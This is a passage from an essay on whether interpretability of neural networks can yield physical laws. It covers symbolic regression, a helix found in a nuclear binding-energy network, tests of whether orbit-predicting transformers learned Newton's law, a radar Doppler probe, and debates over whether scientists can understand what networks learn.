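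The results are weaker evidence of discovery than they appear in the table. Each search returned candidate equations of different lengths, and Patel and Wetzel reported the one that most resembled the known answer. They note that this was often, but not always, the one after the steepest drop in error, which a researcher could find without knowing the answer. When a search returned a polynomial approximation, they widened the range of the data to correct it, but a physicist studying an unknown quantity wouldn't know that a correction was needed.

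The largest of these problems had 16 inputs. A neuron in a weather model can depend on a large part of the atmosphere, and nobody could search for a formula in millions of variables without first reducing them to a few.

### Nuclear physics in the shape of a helix

A researcher can also look for a simple shape among the activations before searching for a formula. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, did this with networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei, mainly the binding energy, which is the energy needed to take a nucleus apart. The data cover 3,363 nuclei. Physicists have had a good approximate formula since the 1930s:

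$$E_B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z^2-Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z).$$

Here $Z$ is the number of protons, $N$ the number of neutrons and $A$ their sum. The first term, the volume term, adds the same binding energy for every particle. The next three subtract energy for particles at the surface, for the repulsion between protons, and for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The last term depends on whether $Z$ and $N$ are even or odd, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

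The network receives the proton number $Z$ and the neutron number $N$ as labels. It learns a separate list of numbers for each value of $Z$ and $N$, and at the start of training nothing indicates that 51 comes after 50. After training, the researchers plotted these lists along the three directions in which they vary most. The proton numbers lay in order along a helix, and so did the neutron numbers.

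This kind of plot can produce waves from data that contain none, so the helix could be an artifact. To test this, Kitouni and colleagues changed the helix and checked how the predictions changed. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, which they compare to the volume term. Widening it made the energy fall more steeply on either side of the most stable nucleus, much as a larger coefficient on the term for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons would. A similar spiral appeared when they trained a network on values from the old formula instead of measurements, but no helix appeared in networks that weren't trained on binding energies. Together, these results are good evidence that the helix is related to binding energy.

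The last hidden layer is easier to relate to the formula because the output is a weighted sum of its activations. The direction in which the activations varied most looked like the volume term. Another alternated between even and odd numbers, like the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that doesn't appear in the formula but matches a known correction for "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, at which nuclei are unusually stable. *NuCLR* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier network, by largely the same team, that also showed signs of magic numbers.

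The researchers say they "(re)discovered" the old formula's physics by studying a network. As Wetzel and colleagues use the words in their review, however, this is verifying rather than discovering, because the researchers compared the directions with a list of known terms. Some matches are also more convincing than others. Almost anything that grows with $N$ and $Z$ will resemble the volume term, whereas a staircase with steps at the magic numbers is hard to get by chance.

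Kitouni and colleagues went on to search for a new formula. They fitted expressions to the last hidden layer and combined them to give the binding energy. The result was more accurate than the standard formula. A direct search on the energies gave less accurate results, which supports the case for fitting a network's parts. By their own account, the new formula is less interpretable than the standard one. The network's predictions contain further corrections to the known theory, and the team was still trying to put these into a form that physicists can use.

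*Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the form of the equation in advance. Its network, WINN, writes the binding energy as a sum of known physical terms and learns how much each one contributes. Two of the terms describe how far a nucleus departs from a sphere. The larger one contributes around 1% of the binding energy for nuclei midway between magic numbers and very little near them, as nuclear theory would suggest. Despite its fixed form, WINN was the most accurate of the three models compared. The same total can usually be split among the terms in more than one way, so the researchers trained the network repeatedly to see how much the split varied. A network of this kind can't identify physical terms that were left out of its equation.

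### Rival formulas and built-in assumptions

Even a successful search leaves several formulas that fit about equally well. One of Patel and Wetzel's candidates for the stiffening spring contained $e^{x^2}$ in place of $x^2 + \tfrac12x^4$. After subtracting the constant 1 from the exponential, the two give 0.284 and 0.281 at $x = 0.5$, but 53.6 and 12 at $x = 2$. Data from small oscillations would hardly distinguish them, and the exponential is shorter. Lemos and colleagues treat their program's output as a set of candidates for further experiments rather than as the one correct equation, which seems right. With formulas, one can calculate where two candidates disagree most and take a measurement there.

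The equation also depends on the choice of building blocks. A search that doesn't include the sine function can't return a formula containing it, and a graph network that adds up separate contributions from pairs of particles can't cleanly represent a force that depends on three at once. Bonneau and colleagues found that triplets of molecules contribute noticeably to the energy of water, so a formula that covers only pairs would be wrong however well the search worked.

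Lemos and colleagues reply that no one can discover a theory without assumptions, and that human physicists also start from concepts such as space, time and force. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a law to emerge from data alone. It is less reassuring about new physics, because the assumptions that made these searches succeed came from people who knew the answer. Newton's third law is safe to build into a model of the planets, but researchers studying a system nobody understands have to guess which assumptions to make, and a wrong guess may still produce a simple formula that fits the data.

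Most of the successes are, understandably, known laws, since a new method has to be tested first where people can check the answer. But such tests are also easier than discovery in several ways, including the choice of coordinates and the choice of the final formula. In a fairer test, one team would simulate an invented law, and another team that doesn't know the law would try to recover it from a trained network.

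### Is a short formula an understood one?

Researchers in this field often call a formula interpretable simply because it is short. Rowan and Doostan (2025) consider this a mistake. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, they examined 16 earlier works and concluded that all of them equate interpretability with brevity, at least implicitly, and that only two also require a physical mechanism.

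One of their examples is an elastic beam, fixed at one end, with a force $F$ pushing on the other. Suppose a search returns

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

for the distance $u$ by which the end moves. An engineer will recognise the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as stiffening at large deflections. But the engineer already knew about both. Now let $F$ be the hours a student spends on revision and $u$ the test result. The formula is just as short, and nobody can say what the second term means. In another example, a search returns an equation for a substance carried along by a fluid. Three of its terms are the familiar ones for flow, diffusion and chemical reaction, and the fourth is

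$$\lambda_4\left|\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\right| c,$$

where $c$ is the concentration. It is easy to write down, but no known mechanism produces it. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were in the same position. They were short and accurate, but Kepler had no idea why they held, and Newton derived them from gravity only about 70 years later.

Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model is interpretable if one can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is a measured component of a model that one can derive. They accept that, by this definition, a revolutionary discovery can't be interpretable when someone makes it.

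Part of this dispute is about words. What Rowan and Doostan call interpretability is close to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability, the connection to existing knowledge. Gambhir and colleagues would say that Kepler's laws were interpretable but not yet explainable, and both sides agree on the facts. Rowan and Doostan's definition also has an odd result for complicated formulas. They count a formula for the energy stored in a stretched material as interpretable, even if it is a full neural network, because engineers know what role the energy plays, which is different from knowing how it depends on its inputs. By that standard Skala, the network for the exchange-correlation energy of electrons, would presumably be interpretable already, although no one can say what its parameters express.

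Their criticism still applies to the dark matter formula. Cranmer and colleagues can explain why heavier and closer neighbours should count for more, but they left the formula's other differences from the hand-made one for a later study. Until someone derives those differences, the formula is a good summary of a simulation.

Rowan and Doostan themselves give the best reason for wanting short formulas anyway. A theorist might one day derive a short equation from first principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws, but has little hope of deriving the thousands of parameters in a network. Errors are also easier to spot in a short formula. In the beam formula, for example, the beam bends less as the force rises above $F = \lambda_1/2\lambda_2$. An engineer can see at once that this is wrong and avoid using the formula for forces that large.

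## Checking whether an accurate network has learned the law

A formula that correctly describes a network also describes nature only if the network's computation follows the physical law. High accuracy on data similar to the training data can't show that it does, because different computations can make the same predictions on such data.

### Forecasting an orbit without a force

A planet that circles a star undisturbed moves on an ellipse. With the star at the origin, every position $(x, y)$ at distance $r$ satisfies

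$$r = p - e_x x - e_y y,$$

where the constants $p$, $e_x$ and $e_y$ fix the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. Three past positions give three equations, which is enough to find the constants. The line from the star to the planet also sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the next position is the point on the ellipse that adds the same area as the last step did. This is Kepler's recipe. It contains no force and no mass, and for a single planet its forecasts are identical to Newton's.

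The recipes give different predictions only if something else, such as a heavy second planet, pulls the first planet off its ellipse. If the data contain no such case, a network's accuracy can't show which recipe it uses, however large the test set.

Other measures of success have the same weakness. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* examines networks that learn to control simple simulated machines and forecast the effects of their actions internally. Some solved the task even though their internal forecasts soon drifted from the activations that the real observations produced. For one network trained on 30 tasks, the correlation between success at a task and the consistency of these forecasts was −0.11. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) points out that a network trained to satisfy a known equation can do so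 almost perfectly while its hidden layers correspond poorly to the causes in the system.

### Ten million solar systems

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes the best-known test of whether an accurate network has learned a law. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They left out the planets' pull on each other because it is tiny, so Kepler's recipe fits all the data exactly. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position by choosing among 7,000 bins for each coordinate. When it forecast 100 steps ahead in new solar systems, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stand still.

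To test whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it a little further on a small new dataset. A network that already works with positions, velocities and masses should need only a few examples to learn something that depends on them. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with a different target calculated from these quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. Each copy should then make similar predictions for two orbits in nearly the same physical state. Instead, the copies often made different predictions for such orbits and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

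The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the eight planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. Its predictions for the other positions were poor. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that fits its predictions. They did this five times, with a different sample of test points each time. In the results, $r$ is the distance and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses:

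| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2/r^2$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers built a simple model that received the true positions, velocities and masses and copied the force from the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples.

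The table is good evidence that the predicted forces don't follow Newton's law. The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the table is much weaker evidence that the network contains five other laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. A formula search always returns a formula, and if no short one fits well, it can easily return a different one each time.

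The comparison was also unfair to the network because the simple model received the planets' masses, while the network received only positions. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit, and the network could hardly infer the mass from the positions. The researchers tried to make up for this by including the true force at two moments of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, but the network would have had to memorise what these values imply about each planet's mass.

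But missing masses can't be the whole explanation. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the masses no longer mattered. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both bodies visibly move and their orbits reveal both masses. The resulting formula, $m_1 e^{-r}$, was still wrong.

### Training choices that change the result

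Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin has its own list of random numbers at the start of training, so the network starts with no information about which positions are close together. The team instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the forecast planet crashed into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. Probes recovered the ellipse best from networks given a history of 100 positions, and the force best from networks given a history of two.

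The network with the longer history and the less precise force made better long-range forecasts, so choosing the more accurate network would have meant discarding the more Newtonian one.

In this reply, Liu and colleagues addressed a weaker question than the original study did, because they used only linear probes and didn't check whether their networks could learn a new task from a few examples. Every orbit also had the same central mass, so the force depended only on position. Their result therefore doesn't show that the networks learned how force varies with mass.

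Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to repeating the original test. They trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 simulated orbits and then fine-tuned them on 25 known forces per orbit, for eight planets and two time intervals. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle to the true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random directions. They also tested the fine-tuned networks on changed orbits:

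| Original training | Ordinary orbits | More elongated orbits | Star twice as heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position only | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| The same, with true forces as an extra target | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Positions relative to the star | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Relative positions and a rule for changes over time | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The rule in the last row rewarded the network if a planet's displacement was enough to predict how its activations would change from one moment to the next. It involves no forces or masses, yet it helped. However, a perfect direction score would require only pointing at the star, which is right for any attractive force, whether or not it falls as $1/r^2$. When Christou and colleagues compared whole force vectors, pooled over all ordinary orbits, the network in the last row was worse than the one in the first, with an error of 0.66 against 0.45.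 (Predicting no force at all would score 1.)

The second row casts doubt on the original test, because this network had true forces as a target from the start and still learned them from a few examples no better than the plain network did. Unless its original training on forces failed, a poor result after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a network contains no information about force. An earlier result supports this, since retraining a whole network on planetary orbits destroyed a force signal that a probe had previously detected. The table comes from a single training run per network and the scores vary a lot between orbits, so none of the differences is certain.

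In the three studies, learning to predict positions did not reliably produce a usable force law, and choices unrelated to gravity, such as how to write down a coordinate, made a large difference. These results do not establish that transformers can't learn Newton's law.

### A radar network and the Doppler law

The orbit researchers tested a law that everyone already knows for a good reason. As one of them explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, good results where the truth is known would justify more trust where it isn't. LAWFUL is a method that uses a known law in this way, but it tests the network as it is, without fine-tuning. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, applied it to a transformer that receives the positions of 53 reflective markers on a walking person and predicts what a radar would record. The training data were real radar measurements.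 The relevant law is the Doppler relation

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the speed towards or away from the radar, $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength, and $f$ is the resulting shift in frequency. Neither $v$ nor $f$ appeared in the training data as a separate quantity.

The researchers took recorded walks and multiplied every marker's movement towards or away from the radar by a factor $\alpha$, leaving sideways movement alone. According to the law, the average frequency shift should then also change by the factor $\alpha$. For each $\alpha$ they fitted a slope $m(\alpha)$ that compares the network's average shift with its shift for the original walk. They did the same for the law and calculated

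$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_\alpha \left(m_{\text{network}}(\alpha) - m_{\text{law}}(\alpha)\right)^2}{\sum_\alpha \left(m_{\text{law}}(\alpha) - \bar m_{\text{law}}\right)^2}.$$

A network that follows the law exactly scores 1. This one scored 0.988 for factors between −1.16 and 1.16, where negative factors reverse the motion. The researchers chose this range because the radar can't resolve speeds above 2.6 metres per second. Outside this range, the network no longer followed the law closely, perhaps because of the radar's limit or because the training data contained no such speeds. Under the law, sideways movement should cause almost no frequency shift, and changing it had little effect on the network's output.

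Chen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They ran the network on an original walk but replaced the activations of selected components with those from the altered walk. Replacing 9 of the 18 components recovered 91% of the score, while replacing the other nine produced hardly any response. Activations from an unrelated moment didn't have this effect, so it depended on what the components had computed for that particular walk.

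Most of the nine components belong to the stage that compares different moments in time. A linear probe could hardly read the speed from the input to this stage ($R^2$ of 0.019). Its $R^2$ was at most 0.213 for any single attention head in the group, but 0.761 for all the heads together. Which moments the heads compared mattered more than the information they passed on. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network estimates speed from changes in distance, using short intervals for fast movements and longer ones for slow movements. That would be a sensible method, but they haven't tested the choice of interval directly.

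LAWFUL provides much stronger evidence than a probe, because it changes the physical situation and checks the response against a law. However, a network that computed $3v/\lambda$ would also change its output by the factor $\alpha$ and get a perfect score. The test therefore supports the proportionality between speed and frequency, but only the network's accuracy on radar data can support the factor of 2. Chen and colleagues have tried the method on only one network and one linear law, and it can't find a law without being given one to test.

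### Interpreting the model and not the world

A network can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. A complete explanation of the network would show how the height follows from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't cause the height. Posner and colleagues use this classic example from philosophy to separate predicting from explaining. They argue that interpretability research is fundamentally limited as a route to discovery because it interprets the model, not the world. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing makes a network organise what it learns into reusable mechanisms. If the network hasn't learned a mechanism, researchers can't extract one afterwards. Posner and colleagues conclude that training itself has to encourage the right organisation.

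The first part of the argument is hard to dispute. Results from the single-cell model Geneformer support it, since the model's features rarely responded as expected from known gene regulation.

In other cases, what researchers found in a network also held up outside it. The bond energies inside Allegro agreed with measured ones, and the dark matter formula taken from a graph network was more accurate than the network itself on dense regions left out of training. Those regions were simulated, so the formula was tested on new data but not on astronomical observations. A description of a network can be a good hypothesis about nature, but it isn't evidence for that hypothesis. In both cases, the evidence came from comparing what was found in the network with other data.

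The two successes also support the second part of the argument to some extent, because the designers had built both networks to add up contributions from pairs. The radar network is a counterexample, because its training rewarded only matching the radar and it still learned to compute speed. Designers also need to know the right organisation before they can build it in. Liu and colleagues cut the history to two positions because Newton's equations need only two, and nobody could have made that choice with the same confidence for an unknown law.

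### A sequence of checks

A scientist who suspects that a network has learned a law can test this with the following checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort. Passing any one of them does not rule out every other explanation for the network's accuracy.

The quickest check is to run the network outside the range of its training data, in conditions where the law should still hold. This can rule out a fit that works only on familiar cases. Christou and colleagues' most accurate network for ordinary orbits had a mean squared error of 0.063, in squared astronomical units. With four planets instead of one, its error was about 50,000, whereas assuming that nothing moves gave an error of 97. So the network had not learned a rule that works for any number of planets. However, such a failure doesn't show what is wrong in the familiar range, and an unfamiliar input format may be part of the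 cause.

Symmetries are almost as easy to test. The mirror image of an orbit obeys the same law of gravity, but the network's error was 27 times larger on mirrored orbits. A symmetry test can rule out a computation that depends on the choice of axes, but it can't identify the law, because many laws share the same symmetries.

Checks of conserved quantities have a similar limitation. A planet's angular momentum per unit mass, $x v_y - y v_x$, stays constant under any force directed at the star, however the force depends on distance. Energy is a stricter test because its formula contains $1/r$. Checking conservation can also reveal differences between networks that accuracy doesn't show. Christou and colleagues' most accurate network conserved angular momentum less well than a similar one with three times the error.

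It is even possible to search for a conserved quantity that nobody has named. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained a video-prediction network called DreamerV3 on films of a swinging pendulum. He then looked for a function $C$ of the activations that makes

$$\frac{\text{average variance of } C \text{ within a film}}{\text{variance of } C \text{ over all films}}$$

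as small as possible, plus a further condition to choose among the best candidates. The search used no physical labels, and the result had a correlation of about 0.97 with the pendulum's energy. In networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy, the search found nothing comparable. Keeping $C$ constant during forecasts reduced the error by about 3%, while random constraints usually increased it. (In one of the three networks, a few random constraints worked better.)

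The next check is transfer to a new task that needs the same law, as in the orbit experiments. Success with few examples can show that the network's internal quantities are useful beyond its original task, provided an untrained network fails with the same examples. The orbit researchers found a clear case of knowledge useful only for the original task in networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks almost always predicted legal moves. When fine-tuned to reproduce the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, for the reasons given above. It would help to run the same test on a network that demonstrably computes the quantity.

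Repeating the training from different random starting values can rule out an accident of a single run. In Bao's study, the best match to energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 in six untrained networks and only from 0.967 to 0.975 in three trained ones, so testing just one untrained network could have led to a false discovery. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) trained networks on mechanics many times. As the training data covered more physical systems, the networks tended to converge on the same theory, although they sometimes formed separate groups with different theories. Agreement between runs can't rule out an error in their shared training data. A hundred weather networks trained on ERA5 would probably all make the strongest hurricanes too weak, because ERA5 underestimates their strength.

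The last check has to be a new measurement, because only this can rule out a regularity that comes from the simulation or the reconstruction rather than from nature. Networks that look convincing can do poorly when tested against measurements. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) probed networks trained on video for the measured force of physical contact. On one dataset, the best probe had an $R^2$ of 0.19 and none of the others exceeded 0.06.

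The most useful measurement is one on which the suspected law and its best rival disagree. Observing a planet with a heavy neighbour close by would help decide between Newton's law and Kepler's recipe, because only the recipe predicts that the planet will stay on its ellipse.

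## What scientists can understand when no word or equation fits

Suppose a network's predictions agree with new measurements, but no known concept matches its activations and no short formula reproduces its output. Perhaps nobody has invented the right concept yet, or the regularity in the data is too complex to state briefly. The regularity may also be simple, while the network's way of computing it may be an artefact of its design or training.

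### A missing concept, a complex rule or an artefact

The force of a fluid on a moving sphere depends on the sphere's diameter $D$ and speed $v$ and on the fluid's density $\rho$ and viscosity $\mu$. An engineer who tried ten values of each would end up with a table of 10,000 forces and no obvious pattern. The pattern appears after introducing two new quantities,

$$\mathrm{Re} = \frac{\rho v D}{\mu}, \qquad C = \frac{F}{\tfrac12 \rho v^2 A},$$

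where $F$ is the force and $A$ is the area of the sphere's cross-section. For a smooth sphere moving well below the speed of sound, $C$ depends only on $\mathrm{Re}$, so all 10,000 results lie on one curve. A network trained on the table might use something like $\mathrm{Re}$ long before anyone gave it a name. (The curve itself has no simple exact formula, and engineers read it off a plot or use a fitted approximation. A new concept can make a regularity manageable without turning it into an equation.)

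Other regularities may have no short description, because there are more possible regularities than short descriptions. For example, six yes-or-no inputs have 64 combinations, so there are $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possible rules that assign a yes or no to each combination. With 15 symbols to choose from, there are at most $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ formulas of 13 symbols, enough for about one rule in 9,500. The laws of nature aren't a random sample of possible rules, and physicists have had remarkable success with short formulas, so this argument shows only that complex regularities are possible.

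A regularity can be real even if it has no short description. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, under which a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance. A network with a million parameters that correctly predicts a billion measurements would be such a description.

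Freeborn also gives an example of an artefact, though he uses it for a different purpose. He trained a small network on a surface with a peak, a crater and some ripples. The formula for the surface has only three terms, but the network has 697 parameters and approximates the surface with many flat pieces, because its nonlinear function is $\max(0,x)$. The edges between the pieces are not part of the surface. A researcher who studied the pieces one by one without knowing the formula could easily conclude that the surface was very complicated.

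Training networks of several different designs helps to identify which edges are artefacts, since those would fall in different places in different networks. Showing that a regularity is too complex to state briefly is much harder. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every dataset, so a failed search might just mean that nobody has thought of the right concept.

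### Krenn's warning

Mario Krenn, who works on AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon produce physics solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because for him the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable chunks. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports his warning in a summary of an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*.

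One such solution may already exist. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") describes how an AI model found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors that works for reasons nobody understands. Explaining this design is easier than explaining a weather network. A detector consists of lasers, mirrors and other parts that obey known physics, so physicists lack only an explanation of why this arrangement works so well. Physicists can remove one part at a time in a simulation, see how much sensitivity the detector loses, and study a simpler version.

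That approach becomes laborious if the parts matter only in combination, because a design with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triplets to test. A weather network also has no predefined list of parts, so researchers have to choose how to divide it. Different sparse autoencoders divide the same activations in different ways.

### Random-looking weights

Krenn sees incomprehensible physics as a problem to solve, but others suspect it may be unavoidable. In *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025) take up the "end of insight", a phrase the mathematician Steven Strogatz introduced in 2007. They suggest that insight may run out for problems such as epidemics and the weather, where processes on very different scales affect one another. Machine learning would then keep extending what people can predict, even without insight.

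Tucny and colleagues examined a network that predicts the flow of a thin gas around cylinders. The gas obeys the Boltzmann equation, which describes how molecules move and collide. When a computer solves such an equation on a grid, each point mostly affects its neighbours, so the large numbers in the matrix it uses lie in bands near the diagonal. The researchers looked for a similar structure in the network's weights, the parameters that connect one layer to the next. In all nine hidden layers, the weights looked like random numbers from a bell curve. They conclude that the network and the equation may be two separate routes to the same knowledge, and that explainable AI might be an unrealistic goal.

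One problem with this evidence is that there is little reason to expect bands in the weights, even if the network had learned the physics perfectly. The network receives one location at a time, as two coordinates plus a number for how thin the gas is, and no hidden neuron corresponds to a point on a grid.

The starting values also explain much of the randomness. Under the standard scheme that the researchers used, the initial weights between two layers of 100 neurons come from a bell curve with a variance of $2/(100+100) = 0.01$. The eigenvalues of such a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches and rotates its input) spread evenly over a disc of radius

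$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.01} = 1.$$

The trained weights had almost exactly this distribution, so by this measure they still looked like untrained ones. The network's learning probably consists of changes too small to affect the overall statistics. Examining the difference between the trained and starting weights would be a better test, as would studying the activations. In the network for nuclear binding energies, for example, the learned numbers for protons and neutrons formed a helix, which a histogram of weights would not have shown.

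Tucny and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and say that one example can't support a general claim. They also argue, without relying on the weights, that people can explain what follows the scientific method because human brains produced the method. Modern networks resemble brains less and less, they say, so there is no reason to expect their solutions to make sense to people. This is a fair warning against assuming that an explanation must exist, but people understand many things that work nothing like a brain, including gases.

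### Theory, skill and partial understanding

Whether insight is ending depends partly on what counts as insight. On the strictest view, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they have an explicit theory of it. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* asks whether neural networks that predict weather help people understand why the weather behaves as it does on a particular day, and notes that many writers are sceptical. One of them, Artem Kaznatcheev, wrote in 2013 that prediction is easier than understanding, and that relying on blind statistics brings quick practical results but sacrifices the understanding that science needs in the long term.

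There is a good case for this view, because other scientists can criticise an explicit theory, derive new consequences from it and apply it where there are no data yet. They can't do any of this with just a forecast of 960 hectopascals off Ireland. But an explicit theory isn't enough for understanding either. Someone who can recite the few short equations of air flow may still have no idea why Thursday's storm will be so deep.

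Another view treats understanding as the skill of anticipating roughly how a system will behave when conditions change, without doing the full calculation. An experienced forecaster can often do this for a storm. In principle, a scientist could learn to do it for a network by repeatedly guessing its output and checking, until the guesses are good. The skill requires no name or formula, so this view is the most hopeful one when neither fits. But a person can become just as skilled with a model that is wrong about nature, and may find it difficult to teach the skill to others.

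Freeborn argues that understanding comes in degrees. He says a system understands a property of the world if its internal model captures real regularities, is reliably connected to the thing it models, and supports good predictions. A memorised table is at the bottom of the scale, and a compact model that works in many conditions is near the top. He concludes that neural networks often understand things, but in a "fractured" way. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject, and their competence comes from many fragments that work locally rather than from a few principles.

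Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a mismatch of this kind in a chess network with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The researchers describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. That may be right, but these layers may instead have dropped information no longer needed to choose a move, or stored it in a form that was harder to read.

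Freeborn's account is about what the network understands, not what its users understand, but people's understanding also comes in degrees. A chemist who can't explain a molecular model as a whole may still know which pairs of atoms matter and how their contribution changes with distance.

Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of scientific evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network's complexity or opacity. This view explains why people learn nothing about nature from a transparent model of a spurious correlation. It is less helpful for the hard case, where the link is already well supported. Even if every test confirmed the energies that Skala predicts, chemists would still want to know what it is about the electrons that produces those energies.

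### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can learn an unnamed concept from a network, though in chess and not in science. It used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

They first had to find concepts worth teaching. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game before it moves. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along a worse one, and looked for a direction $v$, using as few activations as possible, that separates them:

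$$v \cdot h_{\text{preferred}} > v \cdot h_{\text{worse}}.$$

Each such direction was a candidate concept, and the positions that fitted it best became puzzles. To check that a concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the puzzles and tested whether it then chose better moves in others. They also removed concepts they could describe about as well using activations from human games as using those from AlphaZero's games, since people probably knew these concepts already.

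Four grandmasters then solved 36 to 48 puzzles each, in three phases. In the first phase they had no help. In the second they saw AlphaZero's moves for puzzles based on the same concepts, without explanation in words. In the third they solved new puzzles on their own. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points, although they did not learn one of the concepts.

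The gains are encouraging but small. If the puzzles were split equally, each phase had 12 to 16, so a gain of 6 percentage points is one puzzle and a gain of 42 is about five. There was also no control group. The players may have improved because they got used to the format, or because they learned that AlphaZero tends to play unusual moves. A control group of grandmasters who saw puzzles for a different concept in the second phase would show how much of the gain came from the concept itself.

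Been Kim, one of the researchers, bases this approach on the "zone of proximal development", a term from education for what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. According to Newsroom America, the players' comments suggested that they had some explicit understanding of the ideas behind the moves, but it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was. In *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns*, Hall and Vold argue more broadly that people should treat AI as a teacher as well as a tool, and learn how it beat them at Go instead of lamenting the defeat.

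### Puzzles for scientists

Chess is unusually suited to this kind of teaching. The rules are known and complete, and a move that looks strange can be tested by playing on. AlphaZero is also so strong that its moves can serve as the correct answers. But when a scientific network's prediction differs from an expert's, the expert may be right, and finding out can take a new experiment. A grandmaster can also win with a move that nobody can justify, whereas a scientist has to explain the reasoning to colleagues.

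Science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, but past weather might come close. Researchers could pick pairs of old storms for which a network correctly predicted which one would deepen faster and most forecasters would have guessed wrong. Forecasters would study some of these pairs with the answers and then try new ones. The answers would come from records of what the storms did, so the forecasters would not merely be learning to imitate the network. A second group would practise on randomly chosen storms for comparison. However, forecasters might not be able to see the pattern that matters, because a weather map has hundreds of thousands of points, compared with 64 squares on a chessboard.

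If it worked, the forecasters would have a skill, which counts as understanding under one of the views above. Krenn would presumably still want to know the first principles.

### AI systems as translators

An AI system might be able to put what a network has learned into words. Krenn's idea of AI tools that break up difficult solutions is related. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, also discusses how AI is starting to change how scientists interpret models as well as build them, and treats interpretation as a translation problem. Such a system could run thousands of interventions on a network, propose explanations, and discard those that fail.

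The danger is that a language model may give a fluent explanation that has little to do with the network. Because it was trained on physics textbooks, it may explain a network that predicts orbits by describing Newton's law, whether or not the network uses that law. The GPT-5 agents that described every feature of a protein model showed how easily an AI system can produce such explanations.

To test whether a translator describes the network or repeats textbook physics, researchers could train a network on simulated planets whose gravity falls as $1/r^{2.3}$, confirm that the network follows this law, and ask for a translation without mentioning the change. A translation that gives $1/r^2$ would match the textbook law but not the network.

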